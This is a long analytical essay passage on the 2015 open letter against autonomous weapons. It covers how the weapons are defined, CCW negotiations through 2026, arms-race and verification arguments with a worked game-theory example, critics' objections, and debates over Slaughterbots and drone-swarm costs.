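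Governments preferred looser terms. The Department of Defense required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying which levels are appropriate. One could argue that a commander exercises enough judgement by deciding to switch the weapon on. In 2021 Britain opposed weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Involvement is easier to provide than control, and a lifecycle includes years of design and testing before anyone fires the weapon. Campaigners who wanted a person to judge every attack could therefore use roughly the same words as officials who thought existing procedures were enough.

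### The complaint that the idea is obscure

In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Catherine Tessier and Thomas Powers went through the letter almost line by line. Ganascia was a professor at Sorbonne University, Tessier worked at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and Powers is a philosopher at the University of Delaware. They shared the signatories' unease about such weapons but thought the letter's arguments lacked a scientific basis. They found its idea of an autonomous weapon obscure and its prediction that such weapons would soon be deployed unfounded. They also doubted that autonomy would make weapons especially suitable for massacres, rejected the comparisons with earlier weapons, and considered the call for a ban redundant.

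The last of these objections rests on a misreading of a 2012 Pentagon directive. The directive requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding, and it was set to expire after ten years unless the department renewed it. Ganascia and colleagues mistakenly believed that it declared a ten-year moratorium on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Ganascia and colleagues had a more serious objection to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a machine that reacts to a preset signal, for one that steers itself toward a target it has recognised, and for one that searches an area for a type of target. If autonomy only means working without help in a complex environment, guided missiles have long been autonomous. The group preferred to ask which functions people have handed over to software, and how closely people supervise each one. They also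 noticed that the letter had shortened the American definition, and asked what "pre-defined criteria" its quadcopters would apply. Such criteria could range from whether a target is moving, which a machine can check without AI, to whether someone matches a sketch and is trying to hide, which takes a great deal of AI to decide.

The best reply uses their own distinction. They wrote that a soldier used to aim at a particular target, whereas with an autonomous weapon people describe the target in advance by an abstract rule. This is clear enough to sort most of their examples. A missile that steers itself toward a tank its crew has chosen is not autonomous in the letter's sense, but one that searches a valley for anything resembling a tank is. Scharre draws nearly the same line when he asks whether the weapon can search, identify, decide and attack by itself, and neither test requires a theory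 of machine intelligence.

Some cases, like the drone and the two trucks, remain doubtful, but negotiators can settle them. Scharre cites the treaty on cluster munitions, which bans the whole class in plain words and leaves the exceptions to a definition that governments negotiated.

Ganascia and colleagues were right about a different confusion, which this reply does not address. They observed that the letter seems to use "autonomous weapons", "AI weapons" and "AI arms" interchangeably. But a weapon can use AI to plan its route while a human picks the target, and an autopilot can work without any AI. The distinction matters because the letter's purpose is to prevent "a military AI arms race", while the ban would cover only autonomous weapons. Even if they fully complied with the ban, rival armies could still compete to build AI that plans operations or recommends targets to officers.

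### The CCW's definition in 2025 and 2026

The text that the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed in December 2025 is closer to the American definition than to the British one. It defines a lethal autonomous weapons system by what the system can do and does not require human-like understanding. A weapon counts even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets, or if it only damages objects or injures people, despite the word "lethal" in the name. The definition does not distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, although the delegates left open the possibility of excluding some types later.

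CCW negotiators had argued for two years over the word "identify". They dropped it, then restored it in the December text along with the new clause about parameters, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Without that clause, a government might have claimed that its officers had already identified the targets by programming in a description, and that the weapon therefore fell outside the definition. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, the core of the definition is "select". This word separates autonomous weapons from software that only advises human targeters, so the AI tools that the letter's ban would have missed also fall outside the CCW's definition.

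The wording changed slightly again in 2026. Sari (2026) quotes a version in which the weapon acts "without intervention by a human operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, delegates then disputed whether to replace "functionally integrated" with simpler words and whether to keep "can". In another United Nations transcript, one delegation reported that some worried the definition would be too narrow if it left out fire-and-forget missiles. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) called the draft definition workable and urged governments not to narrow it.

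According to the United Nations transcript of the final session, the chair said the group understood the hardest phrase, "specific group of targets", to mean a group that military personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the weapon selects targets within it, the weapon is autonomous. The definition therefore covers a missile set to attack any tank in the valley, but not one fired at an identified column of tanks. The chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

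In the December text, the delegates wrote "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control", combining the Pentagon's "judgement" with the campaigners' "control". They had still been debating what this meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later, a side event listed by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), discussed the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The December text gives the new phrase some content by saying that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, much as Scharre had suggested. States should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and should not let it significantly change its own mission through machine learning. Finally, they should restrict it to "military objects",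 which, read literally, would exclude weapons aimed at people.

The letter proposed to ban any weapon that met its description. The GGE on LAWS instead combined a broad definition with narrow prohibitions, mainly on weapons that nobody could use lawfully or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. A Harpy meets the definition, but an army could still use it within those limits. Russell had told the Lords that a weapon which cannot satisfy humanitarian law "is already banned", and by that reasoning these prohibitions add little to existing law. The measures on human control would add more, but the text introduces them with "should". It is also uncertain whether any of this will bind governments. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CCW's members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose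 legal status was still unsettled.

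## The arms race argument and the case against a treaty

The ban in the Future of Life Institute's letter was a means to an end. The signatories wanted to stop an arms race before it started, and their reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. If any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
2. The race would end badly for everyone.
3. A treaty banning offensive autonomous weapons can prevent the race.

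Russell and Tegmark supported the second premise with their forecast that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and the third with a list of earlier treaties, but they gave almost no reasons for the first.

### Would one country's weapons start a race?

Heather Roff of ICRAC gave some reasons a few weeks later in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015), where she described herself as one of the letter's drafters. She argued that states measure their strength against their rivals', so a gain for one looks like a loss to the others. She quoted Bob Work, the US deputy defense secretary, who feared that a shrinking technical lead would weaken deterrence and make intervention overseas more costly. A country that thinks this way will speed up its forces and automate more of their work. Its competitors will want the same weapons,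 and then better ones. Roff (2015), in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*, concluded that even a war of self-defence would be wrong if the defender fought it with autonomous weapons, partly because using them would probably start an arms race.

By 2016 the physicist Mark Gubrud thought the arms race had begun. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that the Pentagon's 2012 directive had encouraged American work on autonomous weapons and that other governments had noticed. In 2013 Russia moved to create its own versions of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and of a US Navy robotics laboratory. Its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, called for weapons that "strike on their own" and pointed to American developments.

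This is at least evidence of imitation. But Gubrud recalled that the American military had earlier worked on autonomous weapons and given them up because it worried about legality, control and friendly fire. These included CAPTOR, a mine that could launch a homing torpedo at a passing submarine, and LOCAAS, a small cruise missile that would have circled a battlefield looking for tanks or people. A major power can therefore push ahead and then stop without a treaty, so although the pressure toward an arms race is real, the letter overstates it by calling a race "virtually inevitable".

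Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, argued that AI research had always had close ties to defence and that the race was already well under way, so a ban would have to end a race instead of preventing one. He added that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not involve choosing targets, so the ban would not cover them. Geist wanted AI researchers to monitor the technology and talk informally with their counterparts abroad. He hoped these contacts would later lead to arms control agreements, which makes him less opposed to the letter than his title suggests.

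### How a race could end

In the letter, the arms race ends with cheap weapons in the hands of terrorists and dictators. Roff and Gubrud were more worried about a war between major powers. Roff wrote that arms races make armed disputes between rivals more likely to start and to escalate.

Gubrud's argument is about crisis stability, the ability of two hostile states to get through a crisis without either feeling that it must strike first. Autonomous weapons threaten it mainly through their speed. As Altmann explained in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), such a weapon can react within seconds or less. Against an equally capable enemy, a side that waits for its human operators may lose its weapons before it can fire them. Both sides therefore have a reason to let machines decide, which leaves them less time to find out whether an alarm is real.

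Gubrud had held this view since 1988, when a US Navy air defence system shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. He accepted that human error was probably the deciding factor, but he also blamed the crew's reliance on complex automation under time pressure. Walsh drew a more hopeful lesson, telling Communications of the ACM that better target identification by AI, with a human making the final decision, could help prevent such mistakes.

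Two networks of autonomous weapons would be harder to predict than one ship, because hostile teams would design them in secret and nobody could test how they behaved together before a crisis. Gubrud also pointed out that in several Cold War scares, one or a few people had chosen not to escalate, whereas a machine would run its program. He inferred all this from software failures and past near misses, but the mechanism is plausible, and it does not depend on the weapons being cheap or on terrorists getting them.

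Scharre had suggested that governments could reduce the danger by agreeing on "rules of the road" and keeping humans in the networks as a fail-safe. Gubrud doubted that people would stay calm while their screens showed an attack, and thought the weapons might already be fighting by the time they recognised a false alarm. He also thought that governments unable to agree on a simple ban were even less likely to agree on complicated rules. This last point is weak because a ban, though it may be simpler to write, demands far more from a government that wants the weapons.

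The second premise also has to hold for countries that expect to win. In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell wrote that he suspected the American and British delegates disliked his Geneva talk because they thought they had to stay ahead of any enemy with AI weapons. A government confident of a lasting lead might prefer a race to a treaty. But according to Gubrud, even Work admitted that the United States had no monopoly on information technology, which commercial markets were now driving. If so, no lead is likely to last long.

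### A two-state illustration

Bart Selman, a professor at Cornell, told the Future of Life Institute (2017) that an AI arms race should be avoided, but that whether it *can* be avoided "may be a much harder question". In an invented example that shows the difficulty, two rival states each decide whether to build autonomous weapons. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for that state.

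| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by refraining and 2 by building. Building is better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B. Both states therefore build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. Peter Asaro of ICRAC described arms races in much the same way in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, with states pursuing their short-term interests at the expense of their own long-term benefit.

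A promise to refrain doesn't change these payoffs, so a treaty has to make cheating less attractive. Suppose each state has a probability *d* of detecting the other's cheating, and responds by building the weapons too. A cheater gets 4 if undetected and 2 if detected, for an average of 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*. A state that complies gets 3, so restraint holds only if *d* is greater than one half. If the chance of detection is 30%, cheating yields 3.4 on average and the ban fails. At 80%, it yields 2.4, so a state does better to comply.

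The required chance of detection rises with the value of cheating successfully. If building alone in secret were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to exceed seven in eight. If it were worth only 3.2, one in six would be enough. Robert Trager, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a similar point without numbers in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He argued that the major powers could accept the Biological Weapons Convention because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better, so Soviet cheating did little harm to the others' security. The convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet programme stayed secret until defectors exposed it, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Trager expects autonomous weapons to do things that no other weapon can, which would put them closer to the case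 where cheating is worth 10.

Detection also has to come early enough. *AI Verification* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes a test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, under which a system is effective if a state can detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the cheater its benefit. A state that learns of the cheating only after losing a war still gets a payoff of 1.

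Even good inspections do not remove distrust. If A expects B to cheat, complying gives A 2 if it detects the cheating and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 1 + *d*. Cheating as well gives A 2, which is better unless detection is certain. Altmann describes the same fear in real treaties, where parties that meant to be honest may hide weapons because they suspect others are doing so. In the example, a ban needs both a good chance of detection and some initial confidence that the other side will comply.

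### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms inspectors usually look for things they can see and count. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, explained why this does not work for autonomous weapons. The software in a remotely controlled drone may already find, track and rank targets, then wait for a person's "go" signal. Removing the wait could be as simple as changing a setting. To rule that out, inspectors would have to examine the control program, which Altmann thinks armed forces would consider far too intrusive. Even if the program passed inspection, the owner could upload another version soon after the inspectors left.

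A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and gun mounts are visible from outside. But Altmann counts around 40 countries with armed drones and does not expect them to give these up soon. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he quotes, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that limits would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques", according to Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*.

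Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards instead of weapons beforehand. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and commander. The state keeps this record.
2. The station computes a hash of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code. A tamper-proof device with a publicly known design stores the code and the time.
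3. The station sends the code to the weapon, which stores it along with the time it fired. The command must have come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes regularly. Months later, they can request the full record of a suspicious attack and check that it still produces the same code.

The scheme would protect tactical secrets, and Altmann expects it to cost little, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. Its main weakness is that it checks how a state has used its weapons, not what they can do. An army could comply for years while keeping autonomous software ready for a major war, and discovering the violation months after the first attack would fail Nitze's test. Gubrud and Altmann answer that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. That seems more convincing for a swarm that hunts warships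 than for a small drone.

The records would also prove only that a person gave the command. Roff had warned that an operator may push a button and "yet have no meaningful control". CSET suggests other methods, such as looking for AI chips in a weapon and tracing which parts they control. But a chip that helps a drone navigate could also help it choose targets, so finding one would reveal little about whether the drone chooses its own targets.

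States do sign treaties that nobody verifies. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues consider treaties without inspections fragile. Such treaties seem safest where a state would gain little by cheating.

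Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states negotiate outside the CCW, as they did over cluster munitions, with a deadline and voting instead of consensus. That would get around a veto, but it would do much less to limit an arms race if the states building the weapons stayed out. Wan and colleagues nevertheless expect the standard to spread.

### Objections from 2015 and 2016

Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the letter's proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". A ban is unrealistic if states will not comply with it, and dangerous if those that do comply then face enemies that did not. Tegmark, Russell and Walsh wrote a joint response, and Tegmark (2015), in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, thanked Wallace for making the disagreement public.

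In the example, that danger is the outcome worth 1. The fair comparison is with an open race, worth 2, rather than with a world where everyone refrains. Even without inspections, a state that signs and complies can expect to do better than in a race if the other side is more likely than not to comply. It would not have to disarm completely, either. On the day the letter was launched, a signatory wrote in The Conversation (2015) that armed forces could still use any defensive technologies they liked. However, this reply depends on how well those defences work, and governments would first have to agree on which weapons are defensive.

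Jai Galliott, who had once supported ICRAC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, pointed out in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015) that navies already use guns like Phalanx. He also argued that no robot really kills without human intervention, because people program it and a commander decides to use it. Walsh replied in The Conversation with the example of the Korean sentry gun. Galliott used "intervention" to refer to who is responsible for the weapon, while the letter's definition concerns who chooses the target. He accepted that humans need not oversee such a weapon while it is in use, so his argument does not undermine the definition. Galliott also suspected that many signatories really feared sentient robots, and Walsh answered that the letter does not discuss them.

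Galliott's broader objection was that UN bans are "virtually useless", because "bad guys" ignore them and people still lose legs to newly laid landmines. Walsh replied that states had destroyed 46 million antipersonnel mines since the landmine treaty, and that stigma limits the use of weapons even when some states have broken or never joined the bans on them. A ban can reduce harm without ending it. Landmines are also a counterexample to Galliott's point about existing weapons, since they were in use long before the treaty. But Walsh overstated his case when he listed the US Department of Defense, "for the time being", among the supporters of a ban, because its directive allowed autonomous weapons if senior officials approved them.

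Walsh complained mainly that Galliott never described where an unrestricted race would lead. The complaint is reasonable, but it does not show that a treaty would work. Galliott's preferred alternative was "more effective and practical regulation" of what he considered highly automated systems.

In *We're Fighting Killer Robots the Wrong Way*, Wall Street Journal technology columnist Christopher Mims (2015) pointed out that companies such as Google and Amazon were developing much of the technology behind autonomous weapons for civilian use, so banning government-sponsored research would not be enough. In a passage reprinted in Afflictor's *Nonstate Actors And Rogue States Will Create Killer Robots*, he imagined a 2025 in which self-driving cars were widely available and about as easy to turn into bombs as ordinary cars. The experts he cited thought that nonstate groups and rogue states would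 inevitably build killer robots once the parts were cheap. Mims wanted export controls on commercial robots and drones, which Export Law Blog called "a really bad idea".

His objection exposes a tension in the letter. Russell and Tegmark expected these weapons to spread because they need no rare materials, but the same fact makes a ban hard to enforce. Roff's article has the best reply. She wrote that a home-made quadcopter with a gun would be crude and of little use against serious defences. Self-driving cars had needed three decades of development, with government funding and competitions, to get from DARPA's slow and clumsy test vehicle to the models that Google and Tesla were developing. If a treaty stopped armies from putting similar effort into weapons, terrorists would have only the crude version to copy.

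Yet in Roff's own comparison, private companies were by then doing much of the hard work. Mims's point has become stronger since then. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes military systems that run on AI models from civilian projects, and warns that governments may restrict research and the movement of people to gain a military advantage. A treaty could still limit mass production by states, but it would do little to stop a small group from adapting commercial drones.

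Defence analysts mostly wanted to restrict autonomous weapons instead of banning them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, responded to the letter within days. Its *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015) recommended letting such weapons operate only for a limited time or in a limited area, such as underwater, and aiming them only at military hardware. It added that governments would need realistic tests and clear rules on accountability. The commentary drew on work by Horowitz and Scharre. In a February 2015 paper quoted in Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, they had complained that some people were demanding a ban before anyone had agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. Horowitz had also questioned a ban in The National Interest on 15 July, about two weeks before the letter came out, according to the University of Pennsylvania (2015).

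The complaint about definitions was fair in 2015, but it was a reason to negotiate a definition, as the CCW's members later did. Restrictions have the same verification problem as a ban, because a limit of one hour or one square kilometre is a software setting that the owner can change after an inspection. They do have the advantage of forbidding less, since an army that may use autonomous weapons at sea has less to gain by cheating than one that may not use them at all.

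A 2017 analysis in The Cipher Brief argued that a ban could backfire if it kept law-abiding countries from using automation to defend themselves against cheaters. The word "offensive" in the letter was meant to avoid this.

### Alternatives to a full ban

The most developed compromise, which Tegmark's guests discussed in 2019, was a ban on small antipersonnel weapons, modeled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. According to Russell's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, a Russian engineer had invented a musket ball that exploded inside the body. Russian diplomats saw that it could start an arms race and called the meeting that agreed on the declaration's 400-gram limit. Russell says the limit still holds, at least approximately.

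The declaration banned one cruel weapon but let the great powers keep their artillery. A minimum size for autonomous weapons would work similarly. The major powers would keep their larger autonomous weapons, so they would have less reason to cheat, and a modest chance of detection might be enough to deter them. Inspectors could also check a weapon's weight much more easily than its software.

Russell expected a black market to emerge. He preferred a total ban, partly because he thought that moral simplicity had helped the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. Those treaties are strict enough to forbid in war some irritant chemicals that many countries let their police use. The limited ban also fails to address Gubrud's main worry, because it would still allow autonomous missiles and submarines, the weapons most likely to face each other in a crisis between major powers.

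Trager proposed first stopping the weapons from spreading, then developing norms against their use. He argued that major powers generally do not give up militarily important technologies they cannot replace, and that smaller powers will not either if they fear their rivals. The major powers might still cooperate to keep the most advanced versions from other countries, as they have with nuclear weapons. He thought that norms against nuclear weapons, including the treaty prohibiting them, might not exist if those weapons had spread widely. The major powers would have to offer security guarantees to countries that gave up a means of defence, and Trager admitted that the plan might fail.

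The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on materials, the point that the letter emphasised. Governments can restrict the hard-to-obtain materials that nuclear weapons need, but autonomous weapons can use commercial computers and drones. Trager's focus on advanced versions partly addresses this problem, because a reliable swarm is much harder to build than a single armed quadcopter. His plan would also let the strongest armies have the weapons and compete with each other without limit. It might slow the spread to terrorists and dictators, but it would not prevent the arms race that the letter was written to stop.

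## The claim that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass killing

Russell and Tegmark base their account of how an AI arms race would end on a comparison with the Kalashnikov, a simple, sturdy and cheap Soviet rifle designed in the 1940s. Governments made it in huge numbers and sold it or gave it away, and many of the rifles ended up with militias, gangs and rebels. In the Future of Life Institute's 2021 podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*, Russell put the number in private hands at 75 million.

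### The Kalashnikov comparison

The Future of Life Institute's letter expects autonomous weapons to spread as the Kalashnikov did, partly because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or scarce raw materials. This removes only one obstacle. Tanks need no rare materials either, but few gangs own them. The Kalashnikov also spread because it lasts for decades with little care and recruits can learn to use it quickly. A drone may not last as well, because its battery ages and its software goes out of date.

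Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, accepted on a podcast that groups of quadcopters could become widespread. He thought that larger systems, such as uncrewed tanks working with aircraft, would remain limited to advanced armies. He also doubted that money alone would make terrorists competent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had perhaps a billion dollars in resources and tried to make botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, but a member who fell into a vat of the product was unharmed.

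Russell answered that nobody runs a business selling chemical or biological weapons, whereas companies already advertise autonomous ones. A terrorist group would not have to master the technology if it could buy the finished product. He thought amateurs might build tens of weapons in a garage, but 100,000 would have to come from factories supplying armies. In the comments on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, one reader could not imagine anybody selling killer swarms as ordinary goods. Another replied that bombs are already standardised, mass-produced goods, although no one can easily order them online.

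The comparison with Kalashnikovs is strongest if armies buy small autonomous weapons in bulk. It can hold even if no one wants terrorists to have them, since few of the governments that made Kalashnikovs planned to arm gangs.

The letter lists subduing populations among the likely uses of autonomous weapons, along with others such as assassination and ethnic killing. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre, a critic of the ban, called it a "very valid" concern that a dictator's machines would never refuse to fire on a crowd. Soldiers sometimes do refuse, as some did when communist governments fell in eastern Europe, though Chinese troops obeyed at Tiananmen Square. This argument does not depend on price, because a dictator could afford expensive machines and would gain obedience from them.

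### From small weapons to mass destruction

Three months before the letter, Russell argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction, and in later years he put this argument at the centre of his case. The letter itself does not use the words "mass destruction". He reasoned that a gunman fires one rifle and a pilot usually flies one armed drone, so an attacker who wants to strike ten thousand people separately needs a small army. If the weapons find their own targets, one person can launch all of them, and the number of deaths depends on how many weapons the attacker can buy.

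In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder, 2017), Russell compared autonomous weapons to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task as often as necessary. Computer scientists call a system scalable if adding hardware is enough to make it do more. Russell said that when machines do the killing, "you can have as much death as you want", though this leaves out defences and the supply of weapons. Tegmark, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones*, described a million drones leaving the back of a single truck.

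Russell conceded in the same interview that someone with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", who for the time being would do the job better. Autonomy becomes necessary only when the numbers reach the tens of thousands. He did not discuss the intermediate case, in which a few people launch many drones that fly to preset coordinates, like small cruise missiles. This case falls outside his argument, which concerns weapons that pursue individual people rather than hit fixed locations.

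Whether such weapons count as "weapons of mass destruction" depends partly on the definition. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, cites a count of 20 definitions within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, usually nuclear, biological and chemical, and so exclude anything new. Others go by the number of deaths, which would also cover the airliners used in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The label has legal effects because the treaties on the seabed and outer space prohibit placing weapons of mass destruction there but do not define the term.

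Kallenborn concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms qualify as weapons of mass destruction, since they could kill very large numbers of people and could not adequately tell civilians from soldiers. Russell seems to fear the opposite, that the weapons would be selective. In Issues in Science and Technology, he imagined a swarm killing every male between 12 and 60 in a city. The two worries are compatible, because sorting people by apparent age or sex is much easier than recognising a combatant, and someone planning a massacre would tolerate many mistakes.

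The same selectivity makes these weapons tempting in a way that nuclear weapons are not, because an attacker could take a city with its buildings and industry intact. Russell also pointed out that the killing could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, whereas everyone would notice the first nuclear explosion.

Kallenborn told the Future of Life Institute that a million drones might be as destructive as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but he could not imagine a swarm equalling the largest hydrogen bombs. In his study, he also rated swarms as a poor deterrent, because an enemy has many possible defences against drones but could not count on stopping a nuclear missile.

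### *Slaughterbots* and the argument with Scharre

Russell decided that words were not getting the idea across. A very senior US defence official had assured him, "with a straight face", that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the computer network in the Terminator films, which had never been Russell's worry. He wrote a one-page outline for a short film, and the production company Space Digital turned it into *Slaughterbots*, with money from the Future of Life Institute. The film premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017.

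The film runs for just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, and has it destroy the head of a mannequin. He promises that $25 million will buy enough drones to kill half a city and that nothing can stop them. News reports then show unknown attackers using the drones against members of the US Congress and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says that the film combines technologies that already exist, and that there is still time to prevent such a future.

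The film's drones were computer graphics, but Russell says many of his AI colleagues thought its sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction that was 25 or 30 years away. The film had more than 2 million views within about six weeks and, by Kallenborn's count, over 70 million by the end of 2018.

Scharre published his objections on 22 December. According to the opening in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that engineers could build the drones. What he disputed were four assumptions about people and institutions, which Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, quoted in Mind Matters (2018):

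- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He wrote that the US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He thought crude autonomous weapons made from hobby drones were "already too ubiquitous to stop", with or without a treaty, but he expected governments to keep advanced models out of terrorists' hands. He also doubted that a ban would cover the film's drones, because they discriminate so well between targets. That objection applies to a ban on indiscriminate weapons, but the letter's definition includes the film's drones because they select and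 attack people without human intervention.

Russell, Tegmark, Ariel Conn and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, replied point by point in IEEE Spectrum in January 2018. They thought history contradicted Scharre's view of bans, and they called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer. They still found it "plausible" that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, a much weaker claim than the letter's statement that it was "only a matter of time" before terrorists and warlords got the weapons.

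Russell gave more of the reasoning in interviews. He told Crowder he knew of no effective countermeasure, although the Pentagon had been looking for one for more than a decade and some of its work was secret. The navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but it would be little help against a swarm. Defensive drones would have to be waiting almost everywhere an attack might come. Russell and Scharre were partly thinking of different targets. Wire netting can protect a parliament or an army base at modest cost, but it can't protect everyone outdoors in a large city.

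Scharre's assumption about governments is the least convincing part of his list. A state that already has nuclear weapons does have little reason to order drones for massacring civilians, as Kallenborn's doubts about deterrence also suggest. But an army might buy hundreds of thousands of small autonomous weapons to use against enemy infantry, and it could then use them for a massacre even if it had not bought them for that purpose. American officials told Russell that their country would never use weapons in such a way. He thought this missed the danger, because mass-produced weapons do not stay with their first owners.

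In his answer, CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react to it. After recent drone attacks by armed groups in Syria and the Red Sea, he predicted more of them, on a larger scale, with more autonomy and eventually with real swarming. But he did not think that such groups would obtain enough capable drones to justify talk of mass destruction. Kallenborn, who had worked on terrorism before he took up drones, said in 2021 that he had not found the counter-arguments very convincing. Scharre's prediction concerned only non-state groups and did not address what a government might do to a city or to its own people.

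### Aguirre's cost comparison

In 2020 Aguirre compared the cost of killing people with small autonomous weapons and with nuclear ones. He guessed that mass production could bring the price of a drone down to $100. If half of them fail, each death would take two drones, or $200, and he doubled that to cover delivery. At $400 per death, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million.

For comparison with nuclear weapons, Aguirre cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton strike on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. A warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after a development programme costing billions. A $40 million warhead would cost $200 per death, and a $200 million one would cost $1,000. He concluded that the drones would be about as cost-effective as nuclear weapons to make and use, and far cheaper to develop.

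All the drone figures are assumptions, and the success rate matters most. With his other numbers unchanged, the cost per death is $200 divided by the share of drones that succeed. If one in twenty succeeds instead of one in two, the cost rises to $4,000 per death. Killing 100,000 people would then take two million drones and $400 million.

*Reliability.* Russell thought a success rate of 50% would be fine, and that an attacker worried about failures could send three weapons instead of one. If each fails half the time for unrelated reasons, all three fail only one time in eight. But weapons of the same design, running the same software in the same weather, will often fail together, and then the extra two add little. Kallenborn warned that if a swarm of 10,000 drones shares information, one drone's mistake can spread to all of them. If the drones don't share information, many may go after the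 same person.

Nobody had publicly shown coordination on anything like this scale when Aguirre wrote. The largest military demonstration Russell could recall in 2021 involved about 250 drones in fairly simple formations, and he wondered why the technology was not further along. A critic of Aguirre argued in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* that such drones were perhaps not so easy to build or so useful, because no one seemed to be publicly developing them three years after *Slaughterbots*. That was reasonable evidence in 2020, but it is weaker now. Choussat (2026) argues that most of the necessary technology now exists, since very small drones and software that tracks people are both in use at the front, though in separate systems.

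Aguirre's doubling of the price to cover delivery is a round number, not based on any real operation. Small drones have a short range, so someone has to bring them close to the target, and Kallenborn expected longer range and heavier loads to raise the price. Aguirre's price for a warhead also leaves out the missile or aircraft that carries it, which makes drones look more expensive by comparison.

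*Defences.* A success rate of one half might be realistic against people taken by surprise. It would probably fall during the attack, as survivors got indoors, and again before a second attack, as governments put up barriers and bought jammers and guns. Kallenborn expected swarms to be very effective against unprotected targets. An article in Lawfare was more pessimistic, describing civilians' means of defence as limited. Its rough calculations also suggested that mass production would not be difficult.

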